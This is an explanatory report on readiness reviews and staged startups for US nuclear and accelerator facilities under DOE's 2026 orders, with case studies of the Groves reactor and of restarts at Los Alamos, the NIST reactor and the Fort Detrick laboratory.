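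Under the 2024 order, the contractor had to analyse the cause of a finding, write a corrective action plan that addressed it, and assemble evidence that the correction was complete. DOE approved the plans for its own findings, and the startup approval authority named an organisation to verify that pre-start findings were closed. The 2026 order has much less detail on this subject. The contractor closes findings through its normal process for managing safety issues, and the head of the field office or a designee must ensure that the contractor has resolved every pre-start finding. The normal process may well include an analysis of causes, but if it does not, the contractor could, for example, correct three faulty procedures, close the finding, and repeat the mistake that led to the faults at the next modification.

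### The final report and permission

The team ends by stating whether the start can proceed safely. Its report must also say whether the contractor has established three things:

- DOE and the contractor have agreed on a set of safety requirements and put them in the contract or another enforceable form.
- The contractor has carried out those requirements at the facility, or has compensatory measures, formally approved by DOE, until it does.
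- In the team's opinion, the public, workers and the environment will have adequate protection.

Reviewers can check the first two against documents and conditions at the facility, and both respond to the Safety Board's 1992 request that reviewers report on compliance and on any approved departures from the rules. The third requires judgment, and it is needed because a facility could comply with everything in its contract and still have a hazard that nobody had thought to include.

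Site staff commonly see a draft of the report before it is final. In the reviews that the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) described in 2017, DOE and contractor staff checked the draft for factual accuracy, and the reviewers responded to their comments. The team leader then approves the final version, and every member concurs.

Experts will sometimes disagree about whether a problem is serious. The U.S. Department of Energy (2000) gave the team leader the final decision on a disputed finding, but wanted the report to discuss all sides and attach any dissenting opinion. The 2026 order provides for a minority opinion section where appropriate. If five reviewers think the laboratory is ready and the fire protection expert does not, the official should learn this from the report. A majority vote would be a bad way to settle the disagreement, because the other five may know little about fire.

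The section has limited force. The order does not require the official to answer a minority opinion before approving the start. On a contractor's team, a dissenting reviewer who works for the contractor is also addressing a senior official at their own employer. The order requires the team to send its report to that official but not to send DOE a copy. By contrast, copies of a DOE team's report must go to the contractor, the Assistant Secretary for Nuclear Energy and a senior DOE safety official.

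The startup approval authority may approve the start once the contractor has resolved the pre-start findings, put any necessary compensatory measures in place and obtained approval for its plans to correct the post-start findings. The authority gives this permission in a memorandum to the contractor.

Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 order requires a second review if the first goes badly. A contractor could receive 40 pre-start findings, correct them all and then ask for permission. Because a review checks only a sample, so many findings suggest that others remain. The approval authority would do better to refuse permission until the managers have searched the whole facility again and a review team has returned, as happened at Building 559.

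### One review instead of two

Under the 2024 order, a contractor normally reviewed its own facility first, corrected the pre-start findings and then underwent a separate DOE review. DOE's team also assessed whether the contractor's review had been good enough to verify readiness. The 2026 order drops that assessment because only one review now takes place, by either the contractor or DOE, depending on who approves the start.

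DOE had already allowed some overlap between the contractor's review and its own. *Procedure 7. Evaluating and Conducting Readiness Assessments (RAs)*, written by the U.S. Department of Energy's Office of Science under the 2010 order, made an exception for a series of linked starts. A contractor starting a line of glove boxes (sealed cabinets that workers reach into through fitted gloves) could finish its review of one box and let DOE begin there while it moved on to the next.

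The 2024 order went further and permitted parallel reviews in limited circumstances, with both teams examining the same activities at the same time. The contractor had to explain why the reviews could not follow one another and how the teams would stay independent. The Department of Energy (DOE) still required consecutive reviews for new facilities, conversions to a new mission, restarts after long idleness or a DOE-ordered shutdown, and several other cases. Parallel reviews were mainly available after a substantial modification.

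The 2026 order saves time in all of these cases. In the 2003 timeline, the contractor's review came eight weeks before DOE's, and a single review can remove most of that interval. It also spares operators a second round of similar interviews and drills. It may also improve safety, because a single team can't rely on another team to be thorough.

Without its own review, DOE has lost a second chance to find faults. Suppose that each review catches 80 of every 100 serious faults and that the two miss faults independently. One review would leave 20 faults and two would leave four. The real difference is probably smaller, because a DOE team usually began with the record of the contractor's review and could inherit the contractor's assumptions, and because a fault that is hard for one team to see is often hard for the next. DOE has also lost the ability to compare the two reviews. If its team found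 ten serious problems a few weeks after the contractor's team had found none, DOE learned about the contractor as well as the facility.

When a contractor official approves a restart, the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) no longer sends a team to check whether the contractor has judged itself too leniently. When DOE approves the start, the contractor's review is the one omitted, though DOE had expected it to go deeper than DOE's own review. The DOE team may therefore be the first independent group to examine a new facility, which brings back some of the risk that managers will rely on reviewers to find problems.

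A contractor can still hold its own review before DOE's, because the ban on substitutes applies only to reviews that would replace the required one. DOE could also make an earlier independent check by the contractor a prerequisite in the plan it approves. For the first start of a reactor or a large plutonium facility, this would recover much of the protection that two reviews provided. The check would use some of the time saved by no longer requiring two reviews, but not all of it, because the order would not require a second full set of plans and reports.

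## Starting in steps: accelerator commissioning and reactor hold points

Reviewers finish before an operation starts, so neither one review nor two can settle every question. They can check the drawings of a concrete shield, the records of its construction and the calculation of how much radiation will pass through it, but they can't measure that radiation until the machine produces some. They also can't find out exactly how much fuel a new reactor needs to sustain a chain reaction, or how a crew will handle a live machine after months of drills.

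The usual solution is to start at a fraction of full power, compare measurements with predictions, and increase the power only if they agree. Suppose physicists calculate that a corridor beside a new accelerator will receive 5 microsieverts of radiation an hour at full beam intensity, and the limit there is 10. If the beam's energy and path don't change, the radiation rises in proportion to the intensity, so the corridor should receive 0.5 microsieverts an hour at one tenth of full intensity. A reading of 2 would mean 20 at full intensity, twice the limit. The physicists would learn this while the corridor was still well below the limit, and they could look for a gap in the shield.

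The first step can also be too small to reveal a problem. At one thousandth of full intensity, the same gap would add only 0.02 microsieverts an hour to a natural background of roughly 0.1, and the physicists might well not notice it.

Starting in steps limits exposure only if the hazard grows with power and can be measured before it does harm. Liquid helium leaking from a cooling system can displace the oxygen in a room at any beam power, and the 2008 accident at the Large Hadron Collider happened during magnet tests with no beam in the machine. Protection against hazards like these has to be working before the first step.

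### A separate order for accelerators

The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) wrote separate rules for accelerators so that nobody would treat them as nuclear facilities for lack of another framework, according to its *Background (Bases and Rationale)* (1994). DOE issued the first accelerator order in November 1992. Separate rules make sense because an accelerator's beam stops when operators cut the power, although some parts stay radioactive. DOE also requires a criticality safety programme for any accelerator that could have an accidental chain reaction.

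The current rules are in Order 420.2E, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Safety of Accelerators* (2026), which DOE approved on 5 August 2026, the same day as its new order on nuclear facilities. Simple machines with only local effects, such as electron microscopes, are exempt from most of it. For other accelerators, the contractor must have four things in place before commissioning, the phase in which it first tests the beam and checks the machine against its design:

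- a safety assessment document, which describes the facility, analyses the hazards specific to accelerators and identifies the controls they need;
- an accelerator safety envelope, which is a set of verifiable limits and essential controls, such as a maximum beam power or an interlock that cuts the beam when someone opens a door;
- a process for unreviewed safety issues, meaning planned activities or newly discovered conditions whose hazards nobody has yet compared with the assessment and the envelope;
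- a process for accelerator readiness reviews.

The contractor can approve the assessment and notify DOE, but DOE must approve the envelope. The manager of DOE's field office normally approves it, unless a credible accident could expose someone at the site boundary to more than 1 rem (10 millisieverts) or to a comparable chemical hazard. In those cases, headquarters must approve it. The 2026 order applies this threshold to the consequences that remain with controls in place. The 2011 order did not specify this, so headquarters may now review fewer envelopes.

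Suppose physicists want to replace a carbon target with a tungsten one, which will release more neutrons when the beam hits it. They must first work out whether the approved envelope adequately covers the extra radiation. If it doesn't, they need DOE's approval before making the swap. Or a technician might discover a cable duct through the shield that the assessment left out. If the envelope doesn't adequately cover that hazard, the contractor must stop the affected work immediately and get DOE's approval before resuming it.

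The envelope applies throughout commissioning and routine operation. The order doesn't define routine operation, so the contractor largely decides when commissioning has ended.

### Who approves the first beam

Under the U.S. Department of Energy's Order 420.2C, *Safety of Accelerator Facilities* (2011), the field office manager approved the start of commissioning after making sure that an appropriate readiness review had taken place. The manager also approved the start of routine operation. Order 420.2D kept both approvals in 2022. Oak Ridge National Laboratory quoted that order in its compliance plan, which Moore (2023) accepted for the department in *Department of Energy (DOE) Order 420.2D, Safety of Accelerators, Implementation Plan Approval*. The 2026 order removed both approvals.

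| Subject | 420.2C (2011) | 420.2D (2022) | 420.2E (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of commissioning | DOE approves | DOE approves | Contractor informs DOE |
| Start of routine operation | DOE approves | DOE approves | Contractor informs DOE |
| One review covering both | Allowed | Allowed if DOE agrees | Allowed |
| Safety envelope | DOE approves | DOE approves | DOE approves |
| Process for unreviewed safety issues | No approval required | DOE approves | Contractor notifies DOE of revisions |
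| Restart after DOE orders a shutdown for an envelope violation | DOE approves | DOE approves | DOE approves |

A readiness review must still come before commissioning or routine operation. The contractor must ensure that the review is independent and suitably comprehensive, and that pre-start issues have been resolved. In 2022 it had to demonstrate this to the satisfaction of DOE's field manager. Now it only has to inform the manager before starting, and the order sets no minimum notice.

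The change is defensible because DOE still sets the limits within which the machine must run, the operators can switch the beam off, and a manager's signature may add delay without adding much knowledge. But a manager who has doubts must now intervene to prevent a startup, whereas before they could just withhold permission. The contractor, which wants the beam, now decides whether the review was good enough.

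The single-review option is also weaker than it was. A review held before the first beam cannot cover what is found during commissioning. If the corridor receives four times the predicted radiation, the contractor must deal with the problem, but the order does not require anyone independent to look at the results before routine operation begins. Under the earlier orders, DOE's manager could ask for those results before DOE approved routine operation.

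A contractor must immediately stop any activity that violates the envelope, and the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) must approve the restart after a "DOE-mandated shutdown" for such a violation. DOE does not explain whether a contractor also needs approval if it stops the activity itself, as the order requires. If it doesn't, a contractor that stops quickly could resume without approval, while a slower one would need approval after the same violation.

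### A fusion experiment in two phases

The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) has long encouraged contractors to commission accelerators in stages. Its *Accelerator Facility Safety Implementation Guide* (2014), which gives non-binding advice on the 2011 order, describes bringing one section of a machine into use at a time, raising the beam's intensity, energy or power in steps, or doing both. Early measurements at low power can serve as milestones, for example by showing that the shielding works before the power is raised. Readiness reviews can follow the same stages. A later review may leave out anything that hasn't changed appreciably since the last one, if the report justifies the omission.

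NSTX-U, a large fusion experiment at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, holds a plasma (a hot, electrically charged gas) in a magnetic field and heats it with neutral beams, which are streams of fast atoms. The laboratory's rule, described in *Accelerator Readiness Reviews* (Gerhardt, 2025), is to hold a review whenever it asks permission to introduce a hazard specific to accelerators or to change one significantly. The rule is sensible because it ties each review to a hazard instead of a date in the construction schedule.

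The first phase would cover the neutral beams without a plasma. Operators would condition the high-voltage equipment, then fire the beams into calorimeters, targets that measure heat. This would introduce the hazards of direct radiation and, if very cold gas leaked, a loss of oxygen. The second phase would cover the plasma, from the machine's first to one carrying a current of a million amperes.

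The laboratory held an internal dry run for the beams in May 2023, and the formal review followed in June 2025. The six formal reviewers came from five other national laboratories. They answered eight questions, which covered:

- the hazard analysis and safety assessment;
- the envelope;
- the essential controls;
- the process for unreviewed safety issues;
- operating procedures;
- operator training;
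- the laboratory's own system for dealing with problems;
- whether the laboratory had acted on the recommendations from the dry run.

The answer to every question was "yes", in some cases on the condition that the laboratory complete the reviewers' recommendations, which Gerhardt called modest. This is the laboratory's own account of its review, but the Safety Board thought a review of a well-prepared facility should find few faults, and this facility had two years to act on its dry run.

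The laboratory planned the plasma review for early 2026. Because the first review had gone well, the second could concentrate on what the plasma added, including its hazards and whether measurements confirmed the shielding calculations. Tests with the beams alone could not fully confirm those calculations, because a heated plasma also produces radiation. Low beam power did not reduce the oxygen hazard, which depended on how much cold gas the equipment held, so the protection against it had to be ready for the first phase.

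### A review of two working facilities

An accelerator readiness review can take place after a facility has started operating. Jefferson Lab's *Accelerator Readiness Review (ARR) Plan for the Vertical Test Area (VTA)* (2025) covered two facilities in Virginia that already operated under the laboratory's general safety programme. The laboratory wanted to bring them under the 2022 accelerator order, so the reviewers had to judge whether people were following the new rules.

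The review took three days in May 2025 and had eight reviewers. Four came in person from the Oak Ridge, Fermi, Argonne and SLAC laboratories, two other outsiders took part remotely, and two were Jefferson Lab staff. Jefferson Lab also invited three DOE officials to observe. It chose the team from people who had served on its earlier reviews, some of which were internal reviews of the same two facilities. The reviewers therefore knew the laboratory, but some may have been judging whether their own earlier advice had worked. However, the plan forbade them to rely on the results of the internal reviews.

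Jefferson Lab set the team three main questions:

1. Are the elements that the accelerator order requires in place, including the safety assessment, the envelope and the process for unreviewed safety issues?
2. Are the essential controls, the accelerator hardware and the monitoring systems fully operational?
3. Are there enough trained people, administrative processes and resources to operate, maintain and repair the facilities safely?

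A long table divided these into narrower ones. Reviewers were to check, for instance, whether a written procedure covered discoveries that might put a facility outside its envelope, and whether operators were already using the documents and training prepared for the new envelope. Operators of a new machine could not have answered the second question, because they would not yet have operated it. The plan also let reviewers watch staff respond to a simulated upset or hold a round-table discussion instead. A discussion takes less time but is weaker evidence, since people can describe a response correctly and still carry it out badly.

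One instruction in the plan mistakenly names the UITF, a different Jefferson Lab facility, as the one the team should review, probably because someone copied the text from an earlier plan. The mistake is harmless here, but reviewers look for this kind of error in operating procedures.

The team would advise the laboratory's director on whether the facilities were ready and classify its findings as pre-start or post-start. The director would then send the report to DOE's site office and request approval to operate. For the same review under the 2026 order, the director would only have to inform DOE.

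### Loading fuel and reaching criticality

For nuclear facilities, Order 425.1F lets a contractor divide a readiness review into segments. The Department of Energy gives the example of receiving, storing and loading a reactor's fuel before its first startup. Reviewers could check the fuel storage area and the fuel handlers while electricians are still finishing the control room. The main risk is missing something that no segment covers, such as an alarm that the fuel team expects the control room to monitor.

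Each stage of a reactor's start answers different questions:

| Stage | Evidence it adds | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving and storing fuel | Whether staff can handle, count and store the fuel safely | Nearly everything about the reactor |
| Loading fuel | Whether the core approaches a chain reaction as calculated | Control of a sustained chain reaction |
| First criticality at very low power | How much fuel the reactor needs, how strongly the control rods act, and whether the instruments follow the chain reaction | Cooling, and the fuel's behaviour when hot |
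| Raising the power | Heat removal, the effects of temperature, and shielding at higher power | Wear and rare failures |

Neutron counts during fuel loading can warn operators before a reactor reaches criticality. Operators put a small neutron source in the core and count neutrons as they add fuel. Each neutron leads on average to *k* neutrons in the next generation. While *k* is below 1, the chain reaction cannot sustain itself, but the core multiplies the neutrons from the source by 1/(1 − *k*). The multiplication is 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when *k* is 0.99. At criticality, *k* reaches 1 and the inverse of the multiplication falls to zero.

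Operators plot the inverse of the neutron count rate against the amount of fuel and extend the line to zero to predict how much fuel will make the reactor critical. Under a cautious plan, they might add half of the predicted remainder, count again, and stop if the prediction differed by more than 5% from the designers' calculation. A larger discrepancy could mean that the calculation was wrong, someone had loaded the wrong fuel, or a detector was faulty, and the operators would find out before the chain reaction could sustain itself.

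Many reactors first go critical at "zero power", where the chain reaction sustains itself but produces almost no heat. It also leaves relatively little radioactive material in the fuel, so a mistake at this stage is usually easier to deal with. When the start-up company Antares reached zero-power criticality in June 2026, Nuclear News' *Antares achieves zero-power criticality at INL* (2026) described the result as a key validation of the company's reactor physics. Aalo loaded a full-scale core for its own first criticality in July, also at zero power, according to World Nuclear News' *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline*. Neither result is evidence that a cooling system can remove the heat of a reactor at full power.

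The startup plan, one of the core requirements in Order 425.1F, should connect these stages. Where such a plan applies, the Department of Energy expects the plan's tests to check equipment, procedures and operators together. Reviewers can judge the plan before startup, but the evidence it is meant to produce comes later.

### The Groves reactor

Oklo's Groves reactor in Texas went through this sequence in 2026. It is a water-cooled reactor in an unpressurised pool, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Oklo provides updates on DOE, NRC approvals*. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CX-271014* (2026), an environmental record, describes it as a zero-power facility meant to show that Oklo can safely design and build a reactor and to give it experience for later ones.

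World Nuclear News reported that DOE's authorisation in July covered fuel loading, startup testing and operation. Oklo did not need a separate authorisation for each stage, but DOE kept some control through hold points, planned stops that an operator may pass only with permission.

Groves reached criticality at 9:19 p.m. Eastern time on 5 August, according to Nuclear News' *Oklo's Isotope Test Reactor achieves criticality* (2026). The same article lists the reactor's thermal power as 15 megawatts, which is hard to reconcile with DOE's description of a zero-power facility. The figure may belong to a planned production reactor. Operators of a 15-megawatt reactor would have to show that they could remove a great deal of heat, whereas a zero-power reactor produces hardly any.

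The start was evidence that the fuel, the control rods and the structure around them could sustain a chain reaction. The company had never run a reactor on this site, so the start also tested whether the crew could carry out its procedures with real fuel, though one successful start is little evidence of reliability.

World Nuclear News' *US test reactor cleared for operations* (2026) reported on 12 November, 14 weeks after criticality, that DOE had released the final hold point and cleared Groves for unrestricted operation. Oklo planned to use the reactor for training, for measurements to compare with its computer models, and for further tests of the mechanisms that move the control rods.

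Operators can reasonably keep testing these mechanisms after the last hold point, because reliability takes many repetitions to establish. If a mechanism works 100 times in a row, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. That is too many to complete at a hold point, so a reactor also needs backup ways to shut down and limits that assume some equipment will fail.

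### Defining the result that stops the work

World Nuclear News does not report which measurements DOE examined before it released the final hold point, or what result would have led DOE to keep the hold. DOE and Oklo may have agreed on detailed criteria, but without knowing them, an outsider cannot tell whether Groves passed a demanding test or whether DOE would have released the hold after almost any result short of an accident.

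A hold point without criteria can fail even if everyone is competent and honest. In the accelerator example, the corridor receives 2 microsieverts an hour instead of the predicted 0.5, and the next increase in intensity is due the following morning. One physicist suspects the detector, another says the calculation was only approximate, and a third proposes closing the corridor and carrying on. Any of them could be right, but people who choose an explanation after seeing a reading can find one for almost any reading. The team has technically stopped and reviewed the data, but it raises the intensity on schedule while the shield still has a gap.

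The team could have avoided this by writing down an acceptable range in advance. A reading above 1 microsievert an hour at one tenth of full intensity implies more than 10 at full intensity, which is over the limit, so the work stops until someone has found the cause. The range also needs a lower end, because a reading of 0.05 could mean that the detector isn't working or that most of the beam never reached the target.

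As well as numerical criteria, the plan should name the person who decides whether to continue, preferably someone who is not responsible for the schedule, and allow time to analyse the data before the next step. It should also let operators stop if something unexpected happens that no criterion covers. The width of the acceptable range should reflect the uncertainty of the prediction, because if the range is too narrow, normal variation will keep stopping the work and managers will get used to granting exceptions.

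The startup plan requirement in Order 425.1F calls for an "adequate" plan but doesn't mention hold points or results that would stop the work. A review team could reasonably decide that a plan with hold points but no acceptable ranges is inadequate, and make this a pre-start finding so that the contractor sets the ranges before knowing the results.

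## Restarting after an accident or a safety shutdown

Reviewers of a restart can examine the facility's operating record, whereas before a first start they have only predictions. That record includes equipment failures or rule violations at a facility that its managers, and perhaps an earlier review team, had judged fit to run. The reviewers therefore have to judge whether the operator has found and corrected the cause, and whether skills and equipment have deteriorated while the facility stood idle.

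Suppose the safety fan in a plutonium laboratory stops because a worn belt breaks. A new belt gets it running within an hour. But the belt wore out because technicians had skipped three monthly inspections, since four people were doing the work of seven. The shortage of technicians is the root cause, the underlying fault that will keep causing failures if nobody corrects it. If the reviewers look only at the belt, another part that the technicians had no time to inspect will probably break next.

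Skills can fade even in a facility that is running. After a serious violation in August 2011, Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico retrained and recertified the people who handle its plutonium. Its plutonium facility had 16 criticality infractions (breaches of the rules that prevent an accidental chain reaction) in 2011, 15 in 2012, and 15 in the first half of 2013. In a July 2013 report published by the Department of Energy, the Safety Board's staff suggested that the training might have a "half-life". Outside overseers found six of the 15 infractions in 2013, so closer inspection may explain part of the rise. Still, if training wears off within two years among people who handle plutonium regularly, a crew that has handled none for two years may need much more than a refresher course.

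### The plutonium facility at Los Alamos

The facility makes the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. Its workers handle the metal in glove boxes, and a sign at each box lists the kinds and amounts of material allowed inside. Too much plutonium in one place, or water around it, could start a chain reaction.

When the Safety Board's staff visited in May 2013, most of these limits were missing from the operating procedures, and operators usually worked from the signs instead. Of the facility's 419 operations with fissile material, 110 had no criticality safety evaluation, the analysis showing why an operation cannot start a chain reaction. The contractor thought it needed 17 criticality analysts but had only two full-time and two part-time, plus three part-time subcontractors. The staff also found a container of fissile material in a part of a glove box where the limits permitted none. Several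 handlers and production managers argued that this was not an infraction because the box held no liquid at the time.

The laboratory's director paused the facility's programme work on 27 June 2013. There had been no accident, and DOE had not ordered a shutdown. Workers could still move or process nuclear material if necessary to leave it safe and stable, according to Safety Board site inspectors Davis and Verhaagen (2013) in *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending July 5, 2013*.

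At first the director, or a senior manager the director chose, could permit work to resume. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that runs the weapons programme, exercised looser control. Its acting head, Held (2013), told the Safety Board that the pause would last until NNSA was fully satisfied, and that work with solutions or large amounts of plutonium would need independent verification.

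About a year later, NNSA and the laboratory moved the remaining work into a formal restart project. NNSA (2014) required a readiness assessment, the lighter of DOE's two reviews at the time, for every process that had not yet resumed. Welding and inspection needed only the contractor's own assessment. Pyrochemistry, which purifies plutonium with molten salts, and the processing of plutonium solutions also needed a federal assessment.

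The laboratory had promised to do seven things before releasing an operation:

- write the important criticality limits into the procedures;
- decide which procedures workers must follow step by step every time;
- check that each procedure works as written;
- make the procedures and criticality documents available to operators;
- check the signs against the limits, clear up confusing ones and control later changes to them;
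- label material with the properties that the limits depend on;
- give handlers refresher training.

NNSA (2013) reported that by November 2013 staff had walked through about 300 procedures and identified changes to about 280 of the documents that set limits. The shortage of criticality analysts, which had helped cause the pause, now limited the speed of the recovery. The laboratory borrowed analysts from other sites and brought back retirees to mentor new analysts.

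Some low-risk work resumed that month, including operations with up to 520 grams of material. By August 2014 the laboratory had resumed 14 kinds of work, including packaging, measurement and waste handling, with compensatory measures. The project's last federal assessment, of pyrochemistry, ended in September 2016. Verhaagen and Plaue (2016) recorded one pre-start finding in *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending September 9, 2016*. The laboratory's analysis assumed that workers were unlikely to make an error when placing a gas tube above molten plutonium, but the procedure did not control that step rigorously enough to support the assumption. The team leader called several of the site's readiness practices the best in DOE's complex.

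NNSA's field office manager authorised pyrochemistry on 22 September 2016, almost 39 months after the pause (Verhaagen and Plaue, 2016, *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending September 23, 2016*). The laboratory had hoped to finish the project by the end of the fiscal year and finished eight days early, partly because it had reduced the project's scope. In May it had proposed removing solution processing from the project, according to inspectors from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB, 2016). When the project ended, 18 more readiness activities remained for the next two years.

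The laboratory later cited more than 20 readiness reviews as evidence of a significant change in the culture of its workforce. The Safety Board's staff disagreed in DNFSB's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Nuclear Criticality Safety Program* (2018), which describes the work of one plutonium casting crew. The casting operation had passed a federal assessment in April 2016, and the Board's observers thought the standard of work was very high. On 16 August 2017 the staff watched largely the same crew do an ordinary casting, and they again worked carefully and checked the posted limits. The next day the same people moved an object containing plutonium without using a checklist that the procedure required every time. They did not properly check what the destination glove box already held, and the move put it over its limit.

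In May 2018 workers put plutonium salts in a glove box whose sign allowed only oxide or metal. They thought salts were acceptable because the sign did not forbid them, and managers then learned that workers routinely stored salts there. Operations in that room had passed two federal readiness assessments. The staff concluded that people worked to a different standard when managers were watching. Two events are a small sample, but the casting crew is unusually good evidence because the same people used the same equipment under the same rules on both days.

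### The NIST research reactor

The reactor at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in Gaithersburg, Maryland, supplies neutrons for experiments. Operators must latch each of its 30 fuel elements in place, because the coolant flows upwards and can lift a loose one. On 3 February 2021 it lifted an unlatched element, which Newton (2023), the reactor's head of operations, describes in *NBSR Recovery* as floating on a jet of coolant. The fuel overheated and was damaged, and its cladding, the metal that seals in the radioactive material, exceeded the reactor's safety limit for temperature. The safety systems shut the reactor down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Event at NIST* reports that radiation doses on NIST's property were a small fraction of the limits for the public, and that doses beyond it were lower.

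NIST belongs to the Department of Commerce and holds a licence from the NRC, so DOE's orders do not apply. The NRC had to approve the restart because the reactor had violated a safety limit. DOE once had a similar rule for its own facilities but has since dropped it. After the NRC gave permission, NIST's own safety evaluation committee still had to confirm that the reactor met every restart condition before low-power tests began, according to NIST.

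The NRC based its permission on NIST's review of the cause and NIST's reasons for thinking that its corrective actions would prevent the limit from being exceeded again. In its letter of 9 March 2023, quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves restart of NIST test reactor*, the NRC counted both the actions NIST had completed and those it had only committed to take. Many of the commitments came from the NRC's *Confirmatory Order Modifying License* (2022), which took effect in August 2022. A confirmatory order makes commitments a licensee has agreed to legally binding.

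NRC inspectors looked at the procedures for loading, unloading and latching fuel, and at the training of operators and supervisors. They also examined emergency response, the clean-up of the cooling system, the fuel arrangement for the restart, the start-up procedures and the safety culture. Some of these checks were specific to a reactor restarting after an accident. NIST planned to run with some fuel debris still in the system and with a non-standard fuel loading, so reviewers could not assume that the reactor would behave exactly as it had before.

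The restart took 25 months, and almost 18 of them had passed before the confirmatory order. Newton credited the "outstanding efforts" of NIST's staff and the NRC. Low-power operation began in mid-March 2023. Physics Today's *The drought of experimental neutrons in the US nears its end* (2023) reported that the centre's director expected to admit experimenters in May or June, depending on tests.

Recovery work continued after permission to restart. In its presentation to the NRC, NIST (2023) listed further work on procedures, quality assurance and safety culture, a training shift that it had yet to set up, and very close monitoring as the power rose. In June 2023 Newton still described radioactive products from leftover fuel material as a concern. The NRC continued its extra inspections and planned to return to routine ones when appropriate.

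### The Army laboratory at Fort Detrick

The US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases in Frederick, Maryland, studies dangerous pathogens such as Ebola. It must be registered with the Federal Select Agent Program to hold the most dangerous ones. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) suspended that registration on 18 July 2019, according to Army Times' *The CDC shut down an Army lab that's working on an Ebola vaccine* (2019).

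The trouble had started 14 months earlier, when the steam plant that sterilised the laboratory's wastewater failed. The U.S. Army traced many of the later problems to that failure, which forced the laboratory to switch to a new chemical treatment. Emails released by the CDC show officials planning an inspection with the Army's inspector general for 18 to 29 March 2019. CDC records obtained by the television station ABC7 list violations, some labelled serious, from a series of inspections that year. Several violations involved monkeys infected with a pathogen whose name the CDC had blacked out.

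The Army maintained that there was never a risk to employees, the public or the environment, and that nobody had detected infectious agents outside the containment areas. The lack of detections is reassuring about what had happened up to then, but it is weaker evidence of how well the laboratory would have contained a leak, which is what the biosafety rules are for.

Only the CDC could restore the registration, and it said the laboratory first had to correct the deficiencies its inspectors had identified. KFF's *U.S. Government Suspends Operations At Army Medical Research Institute Of Infectious Diseases* reported that a laboratory spokeswoman expected this to take months. The CDC lifted part of the suspension in November 2019. After another site visit, it restored the full registration in a letter of 27 March 2020, a little over eight months after the suspension began.

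By then the coronavirus pandemic had begun, and the laboratory was taking a leading role in vaccine research. In a statement carried by WFMD's *USAMRIID Allowed To Resume Full Operations*, Senator Chris Van Hollen said members of Congress had "fought hard" to get it the resources for CDC approval. The pandemic may have brought the last inspection forward, but it cannot explain the partial reopening in November, before anyone knew of the virus. Politicians can also legitimately speed up a restart by funding repairs and staff, since the money helps the laboratory meet the conditions instead of weakening them.

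### Did the conditions correct the root causes?

Los Alamos is the best place to test this, because its record since the restart is long and detailed. Held sent the Safety Board the seven conditions on 15 August 2013, when the laboratory had not yet analysed the causes. An internal team then read 40 reports on possible infractions and studied 11 of them in depth. It named five root causes:

- managers had not fully embraced their commitment to criticality safety;
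- people's responsibilities and authority were unclear;
- discipline in operations had not improved enough to make up for the shortage of analysts;
- the laboratory's systems for finding problems did not lead to lasting improvements;
- the loss of criticality staff and their knowledge threatened the whole programme.

The seven conditions dealt mostly with documents, signs and labels. The laboratory addressed the root causes in two longer improvement plans. NNSA described the plans as closely linked to the resumption, but the process for releasing each operation was based on the seven conditions, and some of the work in the plans would take years.

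Tabirian (2016), in *DOE Review Identifies Improvements in LANL PF-4 Restart Process*, reported that DOE's own assessors found large improvements in procedures, signs, labels and training. The Safety Board's staff agreed in 2018 that new evaluations were better and that limits now appeared more reliably in procedures and signs. But 242 of about 400 evaluations still fell short of modern standards at the start of fiscal 2018, and only 11 criticality analysts were fully qualified that October. After a glove box was overloaded in August 2017, the laboratory wrote a new plan for improving operations that repeated many of the actions in a plan it had declared complete two years earlier.

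In the summer of 2016, the team conducting the contractor's readiness assessment of pyrochemistry anticipated part of the problem. It questioned whether the laboratory's systems for managing problems could sustain safe operations, according to DNFSB (2016). The team made this a post-start finding, so the restart could go ahead before it was resolved. That was reasonable, but most root causes are longer-term problems that also fit this category. An operator can therefore easily correct the symptoms before the start and leave the causes until afterwards, when it has much less reason to hurry.

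Restart reviews are difficult partly because an inspector in an idle building can check labels but not whether people follow procedures when nobody is watching. In 2013, the outside experts who reviewed criticality safety at Los Alamos could observe little work because the work had stopped. Sending more managers to the floor after the restart, as the laboratory did, improves the work they see. A better test would be to pick glove boxes at random and compare their contents with their signs, because excess plutonium stays in the box after the people who put it there have left.

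Since then the laboratory has corrected some causes slowly and others only in part. Triad took over as contractor in November 2018. Soon afterwards, DOE assessors described behaviour under the previous contractor that had let problems recur and delayed corrections for years, according to *LANL Nuclear Safety Falls Short*, a press report reposted by Nuclear Watch New Mexico. By 2021 the laboratory had the 27 criticality analysts it thought it needed for higher production, though ExchangeMonitor's *LANL Criticality Safety Personnel at Critical Mass for Planned Pit Production* (2021) reported that turnover was higher than managers believed.

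Five years later, the facility still had problems with discipline and training. The Department of Energy's *LANL FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report* (2026) describes improvements by Triad but also a struggle to find lasting solutions to weaknesses that cut across disciplines. In March 2026 Triad paused infrastructure work in the plutonium area because of failures in work control and in staff training and qualification (DNFSB, *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending March 27, 2026*, 2026). In May staff discovered a criticality safety problem that inspections had missed for about two months. The inspectors had overlooked a container of cleaning solution and the volume of an outer container that held small vials (DNFSB, 2026). These events suggest that the restart left some of the 2013 causes in place. They do not rule out improvement, since the facility now has more production work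 than in 2013 and Triad's own staff raised the training problem.

Weak oversight was another likely cause. In 2013 NNSA promised to analyse why it and the laboratory had let criticality staffing decline for so long before acting. According to an article reposted by the Los Alamos Study Group, by May 2026 NNSA's Los Alamos field office had about 75% of its planned staff, and many of the people expected to leave worked on safety oversight. None of the seven conditions applied to NNSA's staffing.

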